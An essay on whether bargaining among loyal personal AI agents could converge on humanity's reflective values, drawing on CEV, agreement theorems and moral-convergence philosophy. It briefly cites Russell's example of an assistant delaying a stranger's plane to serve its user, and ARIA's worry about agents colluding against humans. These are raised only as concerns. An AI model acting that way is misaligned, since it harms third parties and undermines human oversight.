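# Would bargaining among many personally loyal AI agents converge on shared reflective values?

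## The proposal and the terms it uses

A loyal AI agent acts for one person, called its principal (a term from law and economics), and puts that person's interests before anyone else's, including its maker's. Several writers and at least one government agency have imagined a world in which everyone has such an agent and the agents settle their principals' conflicts by bargaining. They might bargain over street noise, who pays for a park, and perhaps eventually what the long-term future should look like.

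Some people hope this arrangement would do more than keep the peace. In the strongest version of this view, a good agent would know its principal very well, including the mistakes the principal is about to make, and would bargain for what the principal would want after thinking things over. Bargaining would take almost no time or money, so no deal that could benefit everyone would fail because it was too slow or expensive to negotiate. Nobody would have to write down the correct morality in advance, and nobody's morality would win by default, because every person would have an equally skilled representative. The resulting compromise would then come close to what humanity would choose after careful reflection. Each agent would need to understand only one person, whereas a central system that tried to compute the same result would have to understand billions.

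A lot here depends on the word "loyal", and on which version of a person an agent is loyal to.

### Loyalty, and to whom

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts the user's interests first. They had in mind assistants like Siri and Alexa, which can steer a shopper toward whatever earns the maker money. They model loyalty on the duty a doctor or lawyer owes a client. They think a machine could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. They also say that users or auditors should be able to inspect the system's goals, and that users should preferably be able to adjust how it trades off, say, price against privacy.

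The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrates a problem with such an assistant. Its user has scheduled a wedding anniversary and a dinner with the secretary-general for the same evening, so the assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty means respecting the user's manners and concern for other people, so a well-made assistant would leave the plane alone because its user would. They would also require agents to give other people's interests a minimum weight and obey some hard ethical limits. They concede that their reply doesn't address amoral users. Apart from the imposed requirements, then, loyal agents would bargain with about as much concern for others as their users already have.

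Aguirre and colleagues think an agent would ideally learn from revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices show they want. A person's reflective values are what that person would value after learning more, thinking longer and removing mistakes they would recognize as mistakes. The two can differ a lot. For example, a smoker's shopping reveals a preference for cigarettes, but her reflective values may well include having quit. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask its user to think again when a request seems to go against the user's own moral sense. But the hope that bargaining would converge on shared reflective values depends on an agent that already knows what its user would conclude after reflection.

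### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known attempt to define what humanity would want on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a future superintelligent AI. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds it. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is A but his "volition" is B, because Fred wanted the diamond and was wrong only about where it was.

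CEV applies the same idea to the whole species and to much more than one fact. It is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more covers cases like the diamond. Thinking faster covers what a person would realize after another week on the problem, and Yudkowsky also includes thinking smarter. To explain the condition about who people would like to be, he imagines that Fred decides to murder a man called Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the murder from Fred's volition.

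The social condition is that people grow up together. People change one another's minds, and Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate who each of us would become by making every decision alone. The AI would then act on the wishes that converge under these conditions and support one another. People's wishes would also determine which of their desires count and how the AI interprets the result.

Loyal agents, each studying one principal, could in theory estimate what that principal would want if they knew more, thought faster and were the better person they wish to be. These estimates would leave out how growing up together might change the principals' values, unless the bargaining itself changed what the principals cared about.

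Yudkowsky also offered some rough measures, which he called ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard it explained. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, you would not understand it.

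Any of these should make the AI more cautious, and they should weaken instructions to act much faster than prohibitions. Yudkowsky also did not want a plain majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

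Distance is the measure that causes trouble for a loyal agent. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should stop at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. He allowed that an AI might require different precautions. Still, an agent that respects the limit will bargain for something close to its principal's current wishes, while one that goes well past it will bargain on behalf of somebody its principal might not recognize.

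Within two days Yudkowsky had revised part of the essay. He now wanted CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking people what procedure they would like instead. He also became wary of compromise, which he could accept in making rules but not in making the rules about rules, because people who must compromise over whether to stop compromising will almost never stop. Any attempt to reach humanity's reflective values by bargaining has to address this worry, because bargaining involves compromise from the start.

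A later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, is clearer that the AI should leave matters alone where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. For example, it would stop a rogue machine from turning everyone into paperclips but would not interfere with pizza toppings. The article compares moral disagreement to a dispute between two physicists, one who believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. A compromise at 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither of them and would be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but they could still agree to have an AI work out the answer from evidence. CEV is supposed to appeal to people who disagree about morality in the same way, as a question they can share before anybody knows the answer. The analogy has limits, and the article concedes that people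 probably do not all have the same moral question in mind.

### One AI for each person, and a lottery

In 2010 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discussed CEV, suggested letting the AIs find the compromise themselves, as an answer to an old problem about adding up preferences. A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. The standard utilitarian method for a group is to average everyone's numbers, but the numbers have no common unit. Suppose Ann gives a seaside holiday 1 and the mountains 0, while Ben gives the seaside 0 and the mountains 2. The mountains win on average. But if Ann's numbers are 10 and 0, which describe the same preferences, the seaside wins.

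The proposal avoids the averaging:

1. Build N AIs, one for each of the N people in the group, and give each AI the utility function of its own person.
2. Name a future date on which a random draw will pick one of the AIs to take over the universe.
3. Until that date, let the AIs negotiate with each other, and help them enforce their agreements if they need help.

A party's fallback position is what it gets if no deal is made, which here is the draw. For Ann, the draw is worth [U(w1) + U(w2) + … + U(wN)] / N, where U is Ann's utility function, w1 is the world that AI number 1 would make, and so on. Ann's AI will accept a deal only if the deal is worth at least that much to Ann under U. This comparison uses only Ann's utilities, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing, and nobody has to weigh Ann's happiness against Ben's. If all the AIs accept the same deal, it no longer matters which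 one the draw picks, because any of them would carry it out.

The author thought the scheme was clearly fair, reasoning that everybody has the same chance in the draw and therefore the same bargaining power. One reader objected that a person who wants 6 units of something could build an AI that wants 12, then have it "concede" the extra 6 in return for favours. Another expected powerful people to laugh at a plan that took away their power. The author accepted the first point but said it was a familiar problem in bargaining theory that AIs will have to solve anyway. In reply to the second, the author said that people could be given unequal weights without damaging the main idea. The author also granted that a person's values might affect their bargaining power, for instance by making them easier to threaten.

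The objection that matters most for reflective values came from a reader, who argued that letting AIs with fixed values fight out their disagreement is not the best way to merge values, just as letting humanity carry on as it is would not be the best way to preserve human values. Someone who merged the preferences directly could ignore how much power each AI happened to have and choose from a wider range of solutions, so they should do at least as well as the bargainers by any given standard of "best". The author agreed that bargaining was probably not the best way, but thought it still seemed better than earlier proposals and might hold a clue to the real solution.

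Both sides of that exchange had a point, but the critic's argument depends on someone supplying a standard for "best", and people disagree about that standard. The discussion ran into a circular problem, because to learn how people want their preferences combined, you first have to combine those preferences.

The random draw has its own flaw, which was discovered through a related idea. In 2009 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed treating moral uncertainty as a parliament to which, as *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* summarizes it, each moral theory sends delegates. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with using a randomly chosen dictator as the fallback for such a negotiation, and Yudkowsky explained it in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the hell they would create is 100 times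 as bad as a good future is good. Suppose any other winner of the draw would give everybody a good future, worth 1. The draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. That person would prefer a future worth 0, so the 1% can demand every resource in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start negotiations from a random dictator.

Some readers of Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* replied that such people are very rare and that their wishes would not survive reflection. Rarity does help, but if they make up 0.1% of the population, the draw is worth about 0.9 to everybody else, and they can extract roughly a tenth of the future's value, a hundred times their share of the population. The reply about reflection is stronger if it is true, but it works only if the agents already bargain for reflective values.

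### Cheaper bargains

More recent writers want agents to bargain for more modest purposes. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time and money. Krier imagines everyone having an AI agent as a personal advocate. In one example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs the road, the agents drop the price. In another example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find a sum that all the homeowners would accept. To keep any homeowner from holding out for a fortune, each privately enters a minimum,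 and software turns the minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Krier promises that agents will make deals. He expects them to settle on stable rules for most issues, mainly because constant renegotiation would use too much computing power. The trucking company doesn't have to start caring about clean air for this to work. He wants agents to keep up with their principals as the principals change, but he leaves open the design question of whether an agent should correct its principal's biases or represent them faithfully. Whether bargaining could reach reflective values depends almost entirely on the answer.

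Krier's agents are also less purely loyal than the ones Aguirre and colleagues describe. They must follow the law first, then their provider's terms, and they are loyal to their users within those limits. Krier trusts competition between providers to keep the agents on their users' side. He would settle some community matters by equal votes instead of money, and he leaves dangers such as engineered pathogens to the state because nobody can sensibly put a price on them.

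The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, uses Krier's truck example in its own plans. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind an ARIA research programme, describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives", which would find partners, negotiate and check that others keep their word. ARIA distinguishes getting agents to coordinate from aligning them with their users and making them intelligent. It concentrates on coordination, where it thinks it can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

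In the thesis, negotiation turns individual policies into a "shared collective policy". These are security policies, rules about things like which data an agent may reveal, so two agents could share one for a single exchange of medical records while their principals agreed about nothing else. ARIA wants the technology to preserve people's "plurality and uniqueness", so everybody coming to value the same things would be an odd result for the programme. The thesis also lists unresolved worries, including agents that collude against humans and the question of who would decide rules for the whole system.

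### Three meanings of "converge"

Ines and Paul share a kitchen. Paul likes to cook meat, and Ines thinks eating it is wrong. Their agents agree that Paul will cook meat only at weekends, in his own pan, and that Ines will take over the cleaning in return. Ines still thinks eating meat is wrong. This is agreement on a deal, in which the agents accept one outcome regardless of what their principals value.

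Suppose that after a year of arguments over dinner, Paul comes to share her view. The two principals now have agreement in values, meaning that they value the same things, and the arguments produced it. The agents' deal did not depend on this agreement, and might even have delayed it if the deal was comfortable enough to give the principals less reason to talk.

The third kind of convergence is a match with the ideal, meaning what an idealized collective would choose. Suppose Ines and Paul knew all the facts about farming and their own motives, and had plenty of time to think together. They might decide that what matters is how the animal lived, and rule out factory-farmed meat every day while allowing other meat. A deal close to that would count as this kind of convergence. The weekend rule would not, because it restricts meat by day rather than by how the animal lived. Paul's conversion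 would not guarantee a match either, since two people can agree and both be wrong.

The proposals from Krier and ARIA aim to get agents to agree on a deal. The 2010 proposal aims to combine values fairly. The larger hope is that the outcome of bargaining will match an ideal, which is what people would want on reflection. Evidence that agents reach deals quickly therefore does little to support the larger hope unless something connects the deals to that ideal.

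### A different standard

Not everyone accepts an idealized choice as the right test. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite wide differences in their moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and put it into machines. Reflection still matters on this view, but it doesn't have to lead people to the same values. Ines and Paul could disagree about meat all their lives and still both endorse the way they decide what happens in the kitchen.

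Gabriel's standard is easier to meet than CEV in one respect, because it does not require anyone to predict what an idealized humanity would want, but it is more demanding than a signed agreement. He insists that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people choose, because people can be mistaken, including about the bargains they accept. In Krier's example, a poor farmer might cheaply sell a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Both agents could have done their jobs perfectly and both principals could have said yes, but the deal would not show whether the farmer could endorse, on reflection, the rules that gave him so little to bargain with.

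## Philosophical arguments: would reflection bring people's values together?

Gabriel's standard can be met even if people never agree about values, but the larger hope for bargaining mostly can't. If Ines and Paul would both conclude, after long thought, that what matters is how the animal lived, their agents have a single answer to aim at. But if Ines would end up rejecting all meat, while Paul would end up thinking that flavour justifies almost anything, their agents have no shared view to aim at. A deal halfway between them might be fair, but it wouldn't be close to what either of them would want on reflection.

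### The case for convergence

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, sets out the main reasons to expect people's values to converge, then rejects most of them. One reason is that many moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Other disputes come from errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. AI advisers should be good at correcting both kinds of mistake.

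People also agree on a lot already. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and some control over their own life. The World Values Survey finds that as countries industrialize and then move to knowledge-based work, their people tend to shift from traditional values toward secular ones, and from a concern with survival toward self-expression. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed strange 200 years ago.

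The remaining disputes may persist because ethics is too hard for us. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". They expect that advanced AI could eventually let each person run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of simulated years. If people disagree about ethics mainly because they can't think for long enough or well enough, these simulations should help.

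A surprising number of people find these arguments convincing. In a summary of the Forethought essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill reports meeting many who think that even a world under one ruler would have quite a good chance of ending up close to the best possible future, including some who don't believe in objective moral truth.

The claim about factual disputes is the best-supported part of this case, and there are theorems about how far exchanging information can settle such disputes.

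### What exchanging information can settle

A person's prior is the probability they give to an event before seeing any evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on forever. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. This holds even if the two have seen different evidence and never tell each other what it was.

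Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Suppose Ann and Ben both begin by thinking that every possible bias is equally likely. After seeing h heads in n tosses, they should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Ann tosses the coin once in private and gets heads, so her probability is 2/3. Ben does the same and gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know that two tosses gave one head, so both move to 1/2.

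Agreeing gets harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Say Ann has seen three heads and a tail, while Ben has seen one head and three tails. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Ben can't tell whether Ann's number is based on one toss or four, so he may give more weight to his own. They each revise a little, announce their new numbers and revise again. Aumann's theorem implies that they will continue until the numbers match.

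To prove this, let P be the set of possible situations that Ann and Ben's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private evidence divides P into pieces, one for each thing she might have seen. Her posterior must be the same number, q₁, in every piece, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the event within P is a weighted average of her posteriors in the pieces, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning applied to Ben's pieces gives q₂. Because Ann and Ben share a prior, these are two calculations of the same probability, so q₁ = q₂.

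Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain the intuition behind the result by saying that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But the two people must be honest, trust each other and calculate perfectly. It also isn't enough for each to know the other's probability estimate. In Aumann's example with four equally likely possibilities, one person says 1/2 and the other says 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but they still disagree because one of them isn't sure that the other knows both estimates. Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) adds conditions that Aumann used without stating, such as common knowledge that both people started from that particular prior.

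People can also agree without sharing useful information. Suppose Ann sees the result of one fair coin flip, Ben sees the result of another, and both are asked the probability that the two match. Each says 1/2, whatever they saw. They agree immediately and have no reason to revise, although together they have enough information to know the answer. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) therefore study separately when two parties who agree will also reach the belief they would have held after sharing everything.

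*The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, found that the length of the conversation needed isn't the main obstacle to agreement in practice, though Aaronson had suspected it might be. Two agents with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages on the order of 1/(δε²). Ignoring a constant factor, getting within 0.1 nine times out of ten would take about 1,000 messages, and getting within 0.01 would take about 100,000. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know, so two people with a lifetime of experience each need no more messages than two people who have tossed a few coins. Each message can be as short as two bits.

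For N agents in a network, the number of messages is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the greatest number of steps between any two of them. Aaronson also gave a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows much faster, exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical.

People don't talk like ideal reasoners with a common prior. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they were such reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, but most people in her position would be pleased if he moved to 15%.

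### Agreeing about the facts and wanting different things

Even if Ines and Paul's agents met all of these conditions, the theorems would bring together only what the two people believe about whether events happen, not what they want. The agents might share everything they know about farming and agree on a 90% chance that the pigs on a certain farm suffer badly, but Paul could accept that estimate and still want the bacon.

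Aaronson's version covers the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1, so the quantity could be a person's satisfaction. Suppose one number measures how much Ines would like a ban on meat in the kitchen, and another measures how much Paul would. With a common prior and enough messages, they could agree that the ban is worth about 0.9 to Ines and 0.2 to Paul. Knowing what each side stood to gain or lose would help their agents, but Ines and Paul would still want different things.

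But if "eating meat is wrong" is a fact like any other, it could be the event in the theorem, and Ines and Paul would have to agree about it too. They would first need a common prior about morality, though, which means agreeing in advance on how much an intuition about pigs, for example, should count as evidence. People who disagree about ethics often disagree about how much weight to give such intuitions.

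The common prior assumption is already doubtful for ordinary facts. The economist John Harsanyi held that any difference in people's probabilities should come from a difference in their information. Aumann admits that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because they may suspect one another of bias. Aaronson goes further and calls the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided". He says that Sunday school lessons partly form a five-year-old's prior, rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions.

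More recent work does without the assumption. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and AI agents would need to reach agreement when even two humans are unlikely to share a prior. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), has N agents who must come within ε of one another on M separate objectives, such as how helpful or how honest an AI's answer is. Nayebi proves that in the worst case, however clever the agents are, they must exchange at least on the order of

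M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

For eight billion people, one objective and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 7 gigabytes per person, again ignoring a constant factor. A thousand objectives would take 7 terabytes per person, which is a lot, but not obviously too much for a world full of AI agents to handle.

The trouble is that this is only a minimum. Nayebi's procedure for reaching agreement has two stages. The agents exchange messages until their beliefs fit some common prior, and then they proceed much as Aaronson's agents do. The number of messages it needs is at most on the order of

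MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the world that bear on an objective. With eight billion agents, N⁷ alone is about 2 × 10⁶⁹. Agents with realistic computing power do worse still. For just two of them, with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's bound on the number of steps far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Someone may find a faster method, since this is a limit for one procedure and doesn't apply to all of them. Nayebi's own conclusion is that trying to encode "all human values" is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives instead.

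As in the earlier theorems, the objectives of Nayebi's agents are fixed from the start. The agents come to agree on how well each objective is likely to be met, but somebody still has to decide which objectives to include and how much each one matters.

### Why longer reflection might separate people

Better information, then, would remove the part of moral disagreement that comes from factual mistakes, at least if people reasoned well and trusted each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that today's agreement about values is a poor guide to whether the rest would disappear, because goods like health and wealth are means to many different ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is satisfying desires can both support building a hospital. But technology may one day let people pursue their ends much more directly. The most pleasant possible life might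 turn out to be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the second person could see as a disaster.

People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy for much of the 19th century and came under heavy pressure from the US government to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Bargaining can produce agreement in values in the same way, when the weaker side gives way and its descendants come to believe in the terms. Such agreement is little evidence of what anyone would have concluded by thinking it over.

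Moorhouse and MacAskill are similarly unsure how far the spread of liberal values reflects growing wisdom. It might also reflect who won the Second World War and the Cold War, or liberal societies' tendency to do well economically. Some past progress also came from mistreated groups who organized and spoke up for themselves. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, but chickens can't do this, and neither can people who don't exist yet or digital minds designed never to complain.

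They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place and walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way each of them goes. But if their headings differ by just one degree, the gap between them will grow from about 17 centimetres after 10 metres to 1.7 miles after 100 miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so on this analogy we are all still near the starting point.

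The analogy holds only if the walkers are on flat ground. If they are in a valley and both tend to go downhill, they will end up in the same place even if they set off in opposite directions. Arguments might similarly lead people to the same conclusions wherever they begin. They generally do in mathematics, but whether they do in ethics depends on whether there is anything for moral reasoning to discover.

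People might not want to act on the values they would reach through reflection, even if those values were admirable. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine you buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical thought you would want to spend the money differently, because you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about a stranger. They suspect that most people would dismiss such advice from their reflective selves, or find those selves alien. People may also choose AI advisers the way politicians choose human ones, for help in carrying out their views rather than to have those views challenged.

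Suppose you want to buy a present, but on reflection you would rather spend the money on a stranger. An agent that served your current wishes would still buy the present, whereas the money would go to the stranger if the agent bargained for your reflective values.

### If there are moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that people are unlikely to converge on the right values, and act on them, whether moral realism or antirealism is correct. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealism denies this.

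If moral realism is true, they expect people's moral beliefs to come closer together, because everyone would be looking for the same truth. But they also expect that truth to be strange and far from what people currently want, and learning it might not change how people behave. Philosophers disagree about the link between moral belief and motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. Externalists think someone could sincerely believe it and feel no aversion. If internalism is right, people might avoid learning moral facts that would push them to act against their own interests. If externalism is right, they could learn the facts and carry on as before, as many people seem to do when they accept that they ought to give more to charity.

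The claim that moral truth would be strange is the weakest part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument. It may well be right, since plenty of people would have found the moral views of later centuries strange, but they can't show it without knowing what the truth is. Their worry that people may be reluctant to learn matters less for idealized people than for real ones. Your reflective values are by definition what you would hold after learning more, so your present reluctance doesn't affect them.

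The worry about externalism is harder to answer. Ines and Paul could study ethics for a million years and come to believe the same moral truths, yet have different reflective values because Paul still cared mostly about food. For reflection to make people's values alike, there would need to be moral facts, as realism claims, but people would also need to be able to find them, and believing them would need to motivate people strongly enough to outweigh everything else they want.

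### If there are no moral facts

The simplest antirealist view that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider is that one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Since people prefer different things, this gives no reason to expect convergence. A more sophisticated version appeals to what you would prefer under ideal conditions. If there were one objectively correct way to idealize a person, people's idealized preferences might converge. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts has no good reason to believe in an objectively correct method of idealization. And if each person reflects in the way they happen to favour, people will differ in their methods as well as their starting points.

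They then argue that ethics has many "free parameters", choices that neither facts nor logic can settle. Suppose two people both come to accept classical utilitarianism and agree that only total happiness matters. They still have to decide what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the odds of such agreement to the odds of two people picking the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. People who aren't utilitarians have more to settle, such as how to trade happiness off against other goods. The method of reflection has its own free parameters, like how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory, and how far you are willing to move from your present views.

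This is a good argument that convergence isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that people will diverge. Humans share a biology and much of their upbringing, so their reflection might settle many of the parameters in similar ways even if there is no moral truth to guide it. Philosophy alone can't rule this out, because it depends on human psychology.

The argument also depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree on a future that achieves most of the value it possibly could, and they assume that very few futures do. By that standard, a small disagreement about the best kind of experience could lose a huge amount of value if each side wants to fill galaxies with the kind it prefers, though the same disagreement wouldn't affect a bargain over street noise.

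### One person, several idealized selves

So far I have treated each person as having one set of reflective values, which might or might not match other people's.

 The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that even one person has a single set of them.

Carlsmith has some sympathy for the idea that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. This view handles simple mistakes well. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. In most cases, though, a person's desires, habits and intuitions conflict with one another, and idealization is supposed to make them coherent. Different ways of doing this may give different results, and there is no independent right answer to check them against.

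A novel could regularly turn its readers into egoists without containing any false statements or errors of logic. If an altruist learns that the novel would convert them too, it is unclear whether proper reflection includes reading it. They might call it brainwashing beforehand, but afterward they would say that reading it was part of proper reflection and be grateful. Reading order could matter as well, so that two equally well-informed versions of the same person end up with different values because one read the Stoics first.

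Carlsmith also imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain their appeal to anyone with a human brain. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead. The example assumes that he would prefer the mirrors if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but that doesn't tell him whether to trust the process.

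Carlsmith objects to letting people choose their own method of reflection because they are often torn about that too, and their current choice could itself be a mistake. Letting their idealized selves choose is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. The idealized selves' approval is also too easy to get. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you would probably approve of the brainwashing afterwards, since it made you care about paperclips.

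He concludes that people have to create their values partly by choosing, and can treat their possible idealized selves as advisers without having to obey any of them. A loyal agent therefore can't simply work out its principal's reflective values, because the answer depends on which method of reflection it selects. If two companies built agents with different methods, the same person could get different reflective values by switching provider. The agent could instead show its principal where several kinds of reflection lead and ask which one to follow, but it would then be bargaining for what the principal chooses now, with better advice.

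### What happens when trained people reflect

Nobody can run the million-year experiment, but professional philosophers are a rough substitute because they spend their careers examining moral arguments. They seem to be unusually reflective. Nick Byrd's *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a study of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on tests of reflection, which measure whether people check an answer that looks obvious but is wrong. Some of them may have been this reflective before they studied philosophy.

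Philosophical training doesn't seem to steady philosophers' moral judgments much. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others from a runaway trolley, and a version of a famous problem about a disease. In the usual form of the disease problem, 600 people are at risk, and you can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. People tend to prefer the certain option when the question mentions the 200 who will be saved, and the gamble when it mentions the 400 who will die, although the choice is the same.

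Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the wording of the scenarios and their order. Both changes substantially affected the philosophers, who were no less susceptible than the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions and descriptions of the scenario didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew the puzzles, had held a stable opinion on them beforehand, or were experts on those issues.

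The experiment doesn't measure whether philosophers agree with each other more than other people do, and a pause in the middle of a questionnaire is very little reflection compared with what CEV calls for. But it gives some support to Carlsmith's worry about order. If the order of two trolley cases can change an expert's verdict, the order of a thousand arguments might change where a person's reflection ends. On a more optimistic reading, an AI adviser could catch these mistakes by showing its principal every version of a question at once. The principal would then notice the inconsistency, but would still have to decide which answer to keep.

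*Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011), a smaller study, addresses more directly whether differences between people persist among experts. It tested people's knowledge of the philosophical debate about free will and compared their judgments with their personalities. Extraversion, which is partly heritable, still influenced judgments about freedom and moral responsibility among people with proven expertise. This finding covers only one trait and one debate, but if temperament influences people's intuitions and years of study don't remove that influence, people are like Moorhouse and MacAskill's two walkers, who set off in slightly different directions.

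### What might still converge

Robin Hanson argues, as Aaronson presents it, that you could easily have been born with someone else's prior, so you have no reason to give your own special weight. The argument may also apply to values, since they too depend on accidents of birth. People who thought hard about this might give less weight to their own values and more to everyone else's, which would bring their values closer together.

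Aaronson answers that understanding another person's perspective is very different from adopting it. He quotes the lawyer Clarence Darrow, who said, "I don't like spinach, and I'm glad I don't", because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hated it. The joke fits values even better than beliefs. Knowing that you love your children because they happen to be yours doesn't usually make you love them less. Some people do become more impartial when they think about such things, but this seems to depend on already wanting to be fair.

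I find a more modest defence of convergence stronger.

A weaker form of convergence would require agreement only on what nearly all reflective people would accept or reject, not on the best possible future. Carlsmith thinks that few of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, even if they disagreed about much else. If this is true of most people, their reflective values could overlap a good deal on what to prevent and on improvements such as curing diseases, while differing on what to build afterwards. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), at least in its later form, needs only this much agreement, because it would not intervene where people's extrapolated wishes conflict.

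Some people's values may also be easy to satisfy together. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who wants their own corner of the world to be a certain way and nothing morally repugnant to happen elsewhere. Such a person could be content with a future that almost entirely reflects other people's values. Moorhouse also describes people who trust that the future will follow something close to their own idealized reflection. He thinks such positions are less tenable than they look, but "not totally doomed". A reader in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target, but asked why anyone should aim at it when steady improvement is more likely to succeed.

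Moorhouse and MacAskill place their hope in partial convergence, in which some people come to care about what is truly best and achieve it through moral trade with everyone else. But MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5–10% of its potential value.

Partial overlap in reflective values would still help loyal agents a lot. They could aim for what almost every plausible kind of reflection supports. An agent could know that its principal's reflective values exclude a world of tortured cats without knowing exactly what those values are. Where reflective values still differ, the agents need a rule for combining them, because more reflection won't settle whose values should prevail or by how much.

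## Theorems on combining many people's preferences

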